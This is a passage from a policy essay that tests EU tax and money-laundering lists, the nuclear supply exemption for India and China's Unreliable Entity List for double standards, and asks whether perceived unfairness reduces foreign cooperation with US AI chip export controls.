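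Lips and Cobham (2017), in *Paradise lost*, applied the EU's criteria to its own members just before the first list came out. They concluded that six of the 28 belonged on it: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, then still a member. All six passed the criteria on transparency and on measures against profit shifting, and failed only the one on "fair taxation". Lips and Cobham could not apply that criterion directly because it relied on information that governments gave privately to an EU working group, so they used a substitute based on a country's tax rules and its place in the global network of company ownership.

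This makes the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. Without the fair-taxation criterion, their list would include no EU members but still at least 28 jurisdictions outside the EU. Cobham also works for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens. But the EU chose a criterion that outsiders couldn't check, and that is a weakness because it prevents anyone from proving the critics wrong.

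They raise a similar doubt about the EU's treatment of the United States, which doesn't take part in the main international system for exchanging bank data automatically. Until 2019 a country could pass the transparency criterion by meeting two of its three parts, and the United States met the other two. They suspect that the EU chose this wording so that the United States would pass. New rules often include a transition period, so the suspicion is hard to prove. The drafters could have answered it by explaining why the criterion's purpose required only two parts instead of three.

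*Clamping down on tax havens?* (Leiden University, 2026) summarises Federica Casano's doctoral research on how the EU treats member states and outside countries. Outside countries usually get one year to change their laws, while member states often get two or more. Costa Rica couldn't comply within a year and went on the EU's tax blacklist, whereas Italy took up to six years to enforce a directive against tax abuse. The European Commission can take member states to court for breaking EU law, but it has no such power over Costa Rica. That could justify the different treatment if court cases brought members into line about as quickly as the blacklist does outsiders, but Italy's delay suggests that they don't.

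Member states must agree unanimously on the list, so even if the rules allowed members to be listed, a member could veto its own listing. Politics may also protect non-members. Paul Tang, who chaired the European Parliament's subcommittee on tax, complained that Turkey stayed on the milder grey list despite repeatedly missing deadlines to share tax data (European Parliament's *EU list of tax havens prevented from living up to its potential*).

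A before-and-after comparison can easily mislead, as in the case of the Cayman Islands. The EU blacklisted this British territory in February 2020, shortly after the United Kingdom left the Union, as IFC Review's *Time for real tax cooperation* points out. The territory had also missed a deadline at the end of 2019 for changing its rules on investment funds. Both events fell within weeks of the listing, so the dates don't establish whether the EU listed the territory because it had lost Britain's protection or because it had missed the deadline.

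### The list that named Saudi Arabia

In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a separate list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. According to the European Parliament, the list included Saudi Arabia and four US territories: American Samoa, Guam, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. DW's *Dirty money blacklist?* explains that such a list takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a month.

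The Council objected unanimously on 7 March. It said the Commission had not used a "transparent and resilient process" that respected the affected countries' right to be heard, according to the EU Delegation to Bosnia and Herzegovina (2019). Reuters' *EU states block putting Saudi Arabia on dirty-money list* describes Saudi Arabia as a major importer of European weapons that had lobbied against the listing. Wahl reports in the law journal eucrim that governments feared pressure from trading partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United States.

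The Council's objection could have been sincere, since any country, rich or poor, has a real grievance if it first learns of its listing from the newspapers. But if the procedure was the problem, most of the same countries should have reappeared once the Commission had fixed it. In May 2020 the Commission published a new method and a list based on it. The new list again included Panama, Botswana, Ghana and The Bahamas, but not Saudi Arabia or the four US territories.

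This also has an innocent explanation. The new method relied more heavily on FATF's own lists, which had not included Saudi Arabia or the US territories, and FATF had admitted Saudi Arabia as a member in June 2019. An auditor would need to see how Saudi Arabia scored under the Commission's first method and which later facts changed the result. Without those scores, the public can see only that the most influential countries came off the list while several with little influence stayed on it.

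### India's exemption from nuclear supply rules

Governments can also keep a rule and exempt a country they favour. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports of nuclear goods, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel to countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if international inspectors can inspect all of the buyer's nuclear activities. India couldn't meet that condition because it has a nuclear weapons programme. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group agreed by consensus to exempt India by name.

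In return, India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It also had a good record of not passing nuclear technology to others. Pakistan wanted similar treatment, but its leading nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Members who treated the two countries differently could point to conduct directly relevant to the purpose of the rules.

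The Nuclear Suppliers Group's mistake was to exempt India by name instead of stating what a country had to do to qualify. It could have offered the exemption to any state that had separated its civilian and military nuclear facilities, accepted inspections, stopped testing and kept a clean export record for, say, 15 years. India would have qualified, and Pakistan, which would not have, would at least have known what it had to do. Israel, which also never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had proposed general criteria the year before the exemption. When India applied to join the group in 2016, China insisted on a common standard for all countries outside the treaty. The demand was fair, even though it also helped China's ally Pakistan.

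BIS has a similar choice with the Emirates. Some of the reasons it gave in July 2026 concern export controls, and it could turn them into conditions that Malaysia or Brazil could meet.

### What trade law forbids

A country denied equal treatment might turn to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its basic rule on goods, the most-favoured-nation rule, covers exports as well as imports. If a member allows exports of a product to one country on favourable terms, it must offer every other member the same terms for like products. Another rule bans most non-tax restrictions on exports, including many licence requirements.

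These rules are stricter than the tests above. They depend on whether the products are alike, and an H100 bound for Brazil is the same product as one bound for Poland. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a higher diversion rate in Brazil would not justify treating the two differently, so a licence requirement for Brazil alone would probably break the rule even if BIS had excellent evidence of diversion.

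The defence is the security exception. A member may take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies.

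In a 2019 ruling on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that panels can review a government's use of the national security exception. They can decide whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to it, but they leave the choice of measure largely to the government. In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' use of the exception for steel and aluminium tariffs and for a rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong. Under this approach, the United States would have a fairly good defence for restricting chips to China, where they could directly reach military users. To defend restrictions on Brazil, it would also have to show that chips sent there could plausibly end up in China.

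China filed a complaint about the US chip controls in December 2022 and asked for consultations, the first stage of a dispute. The complaint has not led to a panel ruling, but China still makes the argument in public. In June 2026 a commerce ministry spokesperson urged Washington to stop "discriminatory measures against China", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The US openly treats China differently under the controls. The dispute is over whether security justifies the difference, and an audit of like cases can't settle that. An audit could test the complaint that Malaysia and Brazil have, because BIS says it named them for a measurable risk.

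Even a winning complaint might achieve little, because the losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and a ruling under appeal doesn't become binding. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of its members, which it has now done 100 times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. In early 2026 the United States made such an appeal in a dispute with China over clean-energy tax credits, as EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* reports.

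### China's lists by the same tests

China's commerce ministry also lists foreign companies, on an Unreliable Entity List whose criteria it published in 2020. A company can qualify by endangering China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It can also qualify if it breaches market principles by cutting off normal trade with a Chinese company or discriminating against one, and causes serious harm. The first ground is about as broad as the American "national security or foreign policy interests", and either government could use the other's wording with little change.

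In February 2023, Beijing put the first companies on the list, Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon missile business, for selling arms to Taiwan. Their being American is weak evidence of a double standard, because nearly all of Taiwan's foreign weapons come from the United States. An auditor would need to find a company from another country that made comparable sales and was not listed.

Two later entries make a better comparison. In September 2024 the ministry announced an investigation into PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, over its alleged boycott of cotton from Xinjiang, and gave the company 30 days to respond. BIS gives companies no such chance before it puts them on the Entity List. The ministry listed PVH on 4 February 2025, the day new US tariffs on China took effect. It listed the gene-sequencing company Illumina the same day, without having announced any investigation. The ministry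 therefore treated the two companies differently under the same rules, and the shared date fits retaliation better than the end of two separate inquiries.

Other Western clothing brands had also distanced themselves from Xinjiang cotton. Consumers in China boycotted the Swedish company H&M for this in 2021, but the ministry didn't list H&M. PVH may have gone further than H&M in its dealings with suppliers. If so, the ministry could show that by publishing its comparison.

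The list's second ground also does badly when applied to China itself. Chinese companies held off buying Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 after guidance from Beijing. If Washington adopted the same criterion, it could name those companies for interrupting normal trade with an American supplier. Beijing would reply that it feared hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. That may be a good reason, but then Beijing has to accept that a foreign company may also have security reasons to stop trading with a Chinese one.

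China has also bargained with its listings. In April 2025 it added American companies to its lists in response to new tariffs, and in May it suspended those measures for 90 days as part of a truce, although the companies had not changed their conduct.

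## What perceived unfairness does to cooperation and compliance

A government may not mind that its list looks unfair, as long as the list works. Finance provides a reasonable amount of evidence on whether lists change what countries do. Much less evidence exists on whether lists would have more effect if people thought them fair, because nobody runs a fair list and an unfair one side by side with the same penalties.

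### What grey-listing costs a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) grey list is a useful test because it doesn't restrict any transactions, so if a listed country loses money, it is because banks and investors chose to avoid it.

Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated the loss from quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Its main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Because capital flows also respond to interest rates, commodity prices and much else, Kida and Paetzold assembled 2,842 possible control variables and used a machine-learning method to pick out those that predicted either capital inflows or listing. In a regression that held these variables constant, inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP around a listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly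 4.6 to 10.5.

That figure depends on the time window around each listing. Kida and Paetzold used three quarters on either side. With one quarter the fall was 4.8 per cent, and with four it was 8.2 per cent. Listings also make up only about 0.7 per cent of their observations, so a few unusual cases could have a large effect. Their simpler before-and-after comparison shows inflows recovering after the initial drop. Outflows also fell, offsetting part of the loss.

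Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in the Inter-American Development Bank working paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller effect, 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million, compared with $1.9 billion on Kida and Paetzold's main estimate. They also looked for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is the best evidence that the listing itself matters, because the weaknesses that led to it would not have appeared overnight.

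After FATF removed a country from its list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the listing's effect reversed. Lagarda and Verastegui think this is because banks find it expensive to rebuild relationships they have ended. If lenders treat data centres the same way, a mistaken chip listing could keep costing a country money after BIS corrects it.

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) compared countries on FATF's blacklist with weighted combinations of other countries that had followed a similar path before the listing. Blacklisting contributed to a significant fall in GDP per person, but only in some countries.

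Other results conflict. The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that international banks move resources away from listed states. Kida and Paetzold report her estimate as a 15 to 16 per cent fall in bank inflows, based on a sample with only ten listed countries. Researchers who later repeated her analysis with 2,680 quarterly observations instead of 656 found no significant effect, and no loss of portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either. Their explanation is that banks consult many competing lists and buy detailed information about individual clients, so they learn little from FATF's list.

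Listing probably reduces inflows, but by less than 7.6 per cent of GDP. The dispute matters less for chips, because BIS can refuse the licence itself and doesn't depend on banks for a listing to have an effect.

### Whether listed countries change their laws

Morse has also studied what governments do after they are listed. In 2009 about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism, and by 2015 more than 100 did. In a talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse said that almost all listed countries adopted such a law within five years, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. She also said that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one. Banks in listed countries often lobbied for the reforms, and governments acted fastest where cross-border banking mattered most.

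This result could hold even if listing does a country no harm, because a finance minister who believes that investors will leave has reason to pass the law whether or not they would.

The comparison is uncontrolled, though. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, while about 20 per cent of the others did, so the listed countries had more room to improve. Passing such a law was also part of what they had to do to get off the list.

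Passing a law is also easier than catching criminals. Fracassi and colleagues cite estimates that authorities intercept, seize or confiscate between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds. This shows that counting laws is a poor way to measure results, although the figure is worldwide and so doesn't show that listed countries are worse at enforcement than others. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance.

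Governments passed these laws despite doubts about the system's fairness. Morse notes that a country such as Fiji may ask why it needs elaborate rules against a crime that is rare there. More than a third of the UN's least developed countries have been on the grey list, according to IFC Review's *A United Front*. FATF has since changed its rules for listing countries to spare some of them, so complaints about fairness may have affected which countries are listed more than how well countries comply.

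### Experiments on fair procedure

Survey experiments can separate the effects of procedure from those of penalties by describing the same body differently to different people. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, did this in four countries, varying what respondents read about how international bodies made decisions and what those decisions achieved. Both affected how legitimate people thought the bodies were. But fewer of the qualities tested mattered for security bodies than for economic ones, and a chip list is closer to security.

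Across a large number of experiments, Esaiasson and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, found that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that acceptance depended far more on whether they liked the outcome. They studied decisions by democratic governments, not international bodies. If the same is true of chip controls, giving a Malaysian minister full reasons for a listing will make the minister only slightly less angry.

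Both studies measured the attitudes of ordinary people, while chip controls depend on what officials do. A customs chief may carry out an order that seems unfair because he has a budget to protect and answers to a minister. Public opinion can still matter indirectly, because an elected government loses support when it appears to take orders from Washington.

### What nuclear double standards changed

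The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has an open double standard. It recognises five nuclear powers and forbids all its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament, and other governments have complained for decades that the five haven't done enough. Yet nearly every country joined, and by 2025 only North Korea had announced that it was leaving.

The complaint has had more effect on voluntary commitments. The Additional Protocol is voluntary and gives international inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear activities. Brazil has not signed it, and declared in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Egypt has also refused to sign, citing Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

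Brazil and Egypt also had other reasons to refuse the protocol. Brazil wanted to protect the design of its uranium centrifuges and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Egypt keeps some diplomatic leverage by holding out. Indonesia and South Africa have also criticised the nuclear powers for failing to disarm, but both accepted the protocol. The complaint about disarmament therefore doesn't explain by itself who refused, although it gave Brazil and Egypt a respectable reason to do so.

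Research mostly supports this reading. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, examined several ways disarmament might encourage other states to cooperate and expected the effect to be modest. Gibbons (2022), in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, found that a state's ties to the United States explained much of how readily it joined non-proliferation agreements. States without close ties needed more persuasion or pressure.

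India's 2008 exemption from the nuclear supply rules caused a different problem. Around 2010, China went ahead with plans to sell Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them. China had its own reasons for the sale and had already built reactors there, but the United States was in a weak position to object after winning an exemption for its own partner. An exception can thus reduce compliance by giving another supplier an excuse, even if no buyer acts out of resentment.

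### How resentment could weaken chip controls

Chip controls could lose cooperation in several ways, but the five-country list is too new for its effects to show, so most of the evidence comes from earlier disputes.

Customs services could stop helping, though so far the threat of restrictions seems to have increased cooperation. In July 2025 Malaysia began to require permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips, shortly after reports that Washington was drafting restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, which Malaysia had an obvious interest in avoiding. BIS listed it anyway 16 months later, and other governments may conclude that such measures won't keep them off the list. That would weaken cooperation even among officials who don't care whether the listing was fair.

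A government could also refuse to let American inspectors in, though Singapore allowed the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed. The most informative case dates from October 2022, when BIS announced that if a government kept blocking checks on its companies, BIS would put those companies first on its Unverified List, for buyers it couldn't verify, and then on the Entity List. China had long obstructed such visits but began to allow more of them, and in December BIS took 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia kept refusing, and BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List. Beijing thought the controls no fairer than before, so self-interest explains its change of conduct much better than perceived fairness does.

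Buyers who resent the controls could turn to Chinese suppliers. On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. Resentment probably did not motivate the project, because Washington had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule a week before the announcement. The withdrawal suggests that Malaysia was worried about losing access to American technology.

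Brazil offers some evidence of resentment. Antonelli (2026), a director of the Brazilian institute Atlantos, wrote in the magazine Exame that Washington had sent "a message of distrust" by listing the country. She accepted the American security argument but recommended buying from American, European and Asian suppliers so that Brazil would be harder to pressure. A buyer that fears losing its only supplier would diversify even if it thought the listing fair. Perceived unfairness may strengthen that fear, because a country that doesn't know why it was listed can't predict what will happen next. But Antonelli is only one commentator, and her column isn't evidence of what the Brazilian government will buy.

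Governments could retaliate, and third countries can be drawn into the dispute. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, citing poor governance at the company. The day before, BIS had issued the Affiliates Rule, which would have covered Nexperia because its parent was on the Entity List. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories within days, which left carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Beijing called the Dutch action improper, but it also had a valuable company to protect and an effective way to do so. Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies to choose* lists earlier Chinese retaliation against South Korean, Australian and Japanese companies over their governments' policies. Singapore and Malaysia therefore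 have reason to fear Beijing's response to their help with US controls, whatever they think of the controls.

Finally, a country can punish companies for obeying foreign sanctions. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that companies implementing the restriction could violate the country's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Okun and Viterale recount. Under that law, a Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against it. A data centre in Johor that rejected Huawei to comply with the US rules might therefore be sued in China.

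The European Union tried a similar law in 2018, when it forbade its companies to comply with the sanctions the United States had restored on Iran. European governments considered the sanctions illegitimate, yet the French oil company Total and many others left Iran because they couldn't risk losing American banks and customers. China's law may have more force, because many companies need the Chinese market as well as American technology. In that case, companies would compare their likely losses on each side, and the fairness of the US list would matter mainly as an argument in court.

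### Whether a supplier needs consent

These cases support an objection to spending much effort on perceived fairness. A supplier that controls a scarce good can obtain compliance without consent, and the United States did so without waiting for everyone to agree that its rules were fair. China admitted inspectors while denouncing the controls, and European companies left Iran against their own governments' wishes. The Emirati AI company G42 said that it had removed Chinese hardware and sold its Chinese investments to keep access to American technology.

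How long this holds depends partly on the alternatives to US chips. In early 2025 CSIS put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia. Huawei's best chip that year, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three-quarters of an H100's and a third of a B200's. Huawei's supply was an even tighter limit. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for China. If all of them were 910Cs, they would equal about 152,000 H100s, only about three times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a single middle-tier country.

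On those figures, Malaysia could not have replaced its supply of American chips in 2025, though Chinese production may have grown substantially since. Many buyers also don't need a substitute that matches the best American chip, because they want to run finished models rather than train the most advanced ones. A country that resents being listed has more reason to pay for a mid-range alternative before it makes commercial sense. That would speed up the drift from American control that CSIS feared, and the loss of leverage would appear years after the listing that helped cause it.

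The objection is weaker where enforcement depends on foreign officials. BIS's few officers abroad can't search a warehouse in Johor or arrest its owner. They need local officials to open crates, pass on tips and follow a case after they leave. Washington can easily check whether a government has passed a law or admitted an inspector, but it has trouble checking how carefully a customs officer looked.

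This difference affects when unfairness matters. Suppose a government does what Washington asks only if

d × P > C + U

where d is the chance that Washington would notice a failure, P is the penalty it would then impose, C is the cost of the task, and U is the political cost of helping to enforce a list that voters think unfair. Let P be $40 million, C $10 million and U $5 million.

If the task is to pass a law, Washington is certain to notice a failure, so d is 1. The government complies even if it is resentful, because the $40 million penalty is more than the $15 million total cost. If the task is careful customs work and d is 0.3, the expected penalty is only $12 million. That is more than the $10 million cost of the work, but less than the $15 million total once resentment adds $5 million, so a resentful government does not carry out the inspections.

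A supplier can respond by raising the penalty. At $60 million, the expected penalty for careless customs work is $18 million, and the government complies again. But a harsher penalty may look more unfair and raise U. Better monitoring would raise d without that drawback. If chips reported their own location, as the Chip Security Act would require, Washington would rely less on local customs officers to notice a missing shipment, though it would still need the local police to recover the chips.

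Nobody has measured U for chip controls, but BIS could learn something about it at little expense. It could attach a fuller explanation of the suspected diversion to a random half of its requests for help from foreign customs services, then compare how often, how quickly and how thoroughly officials responded. The penalty for ignoring a request would be the same in both halves. Better responses to the explained requests would suggest that giving reasons produces some cooperation that the threat of losing chips does not, although some of the improvement might come from officials knowing what to look for.
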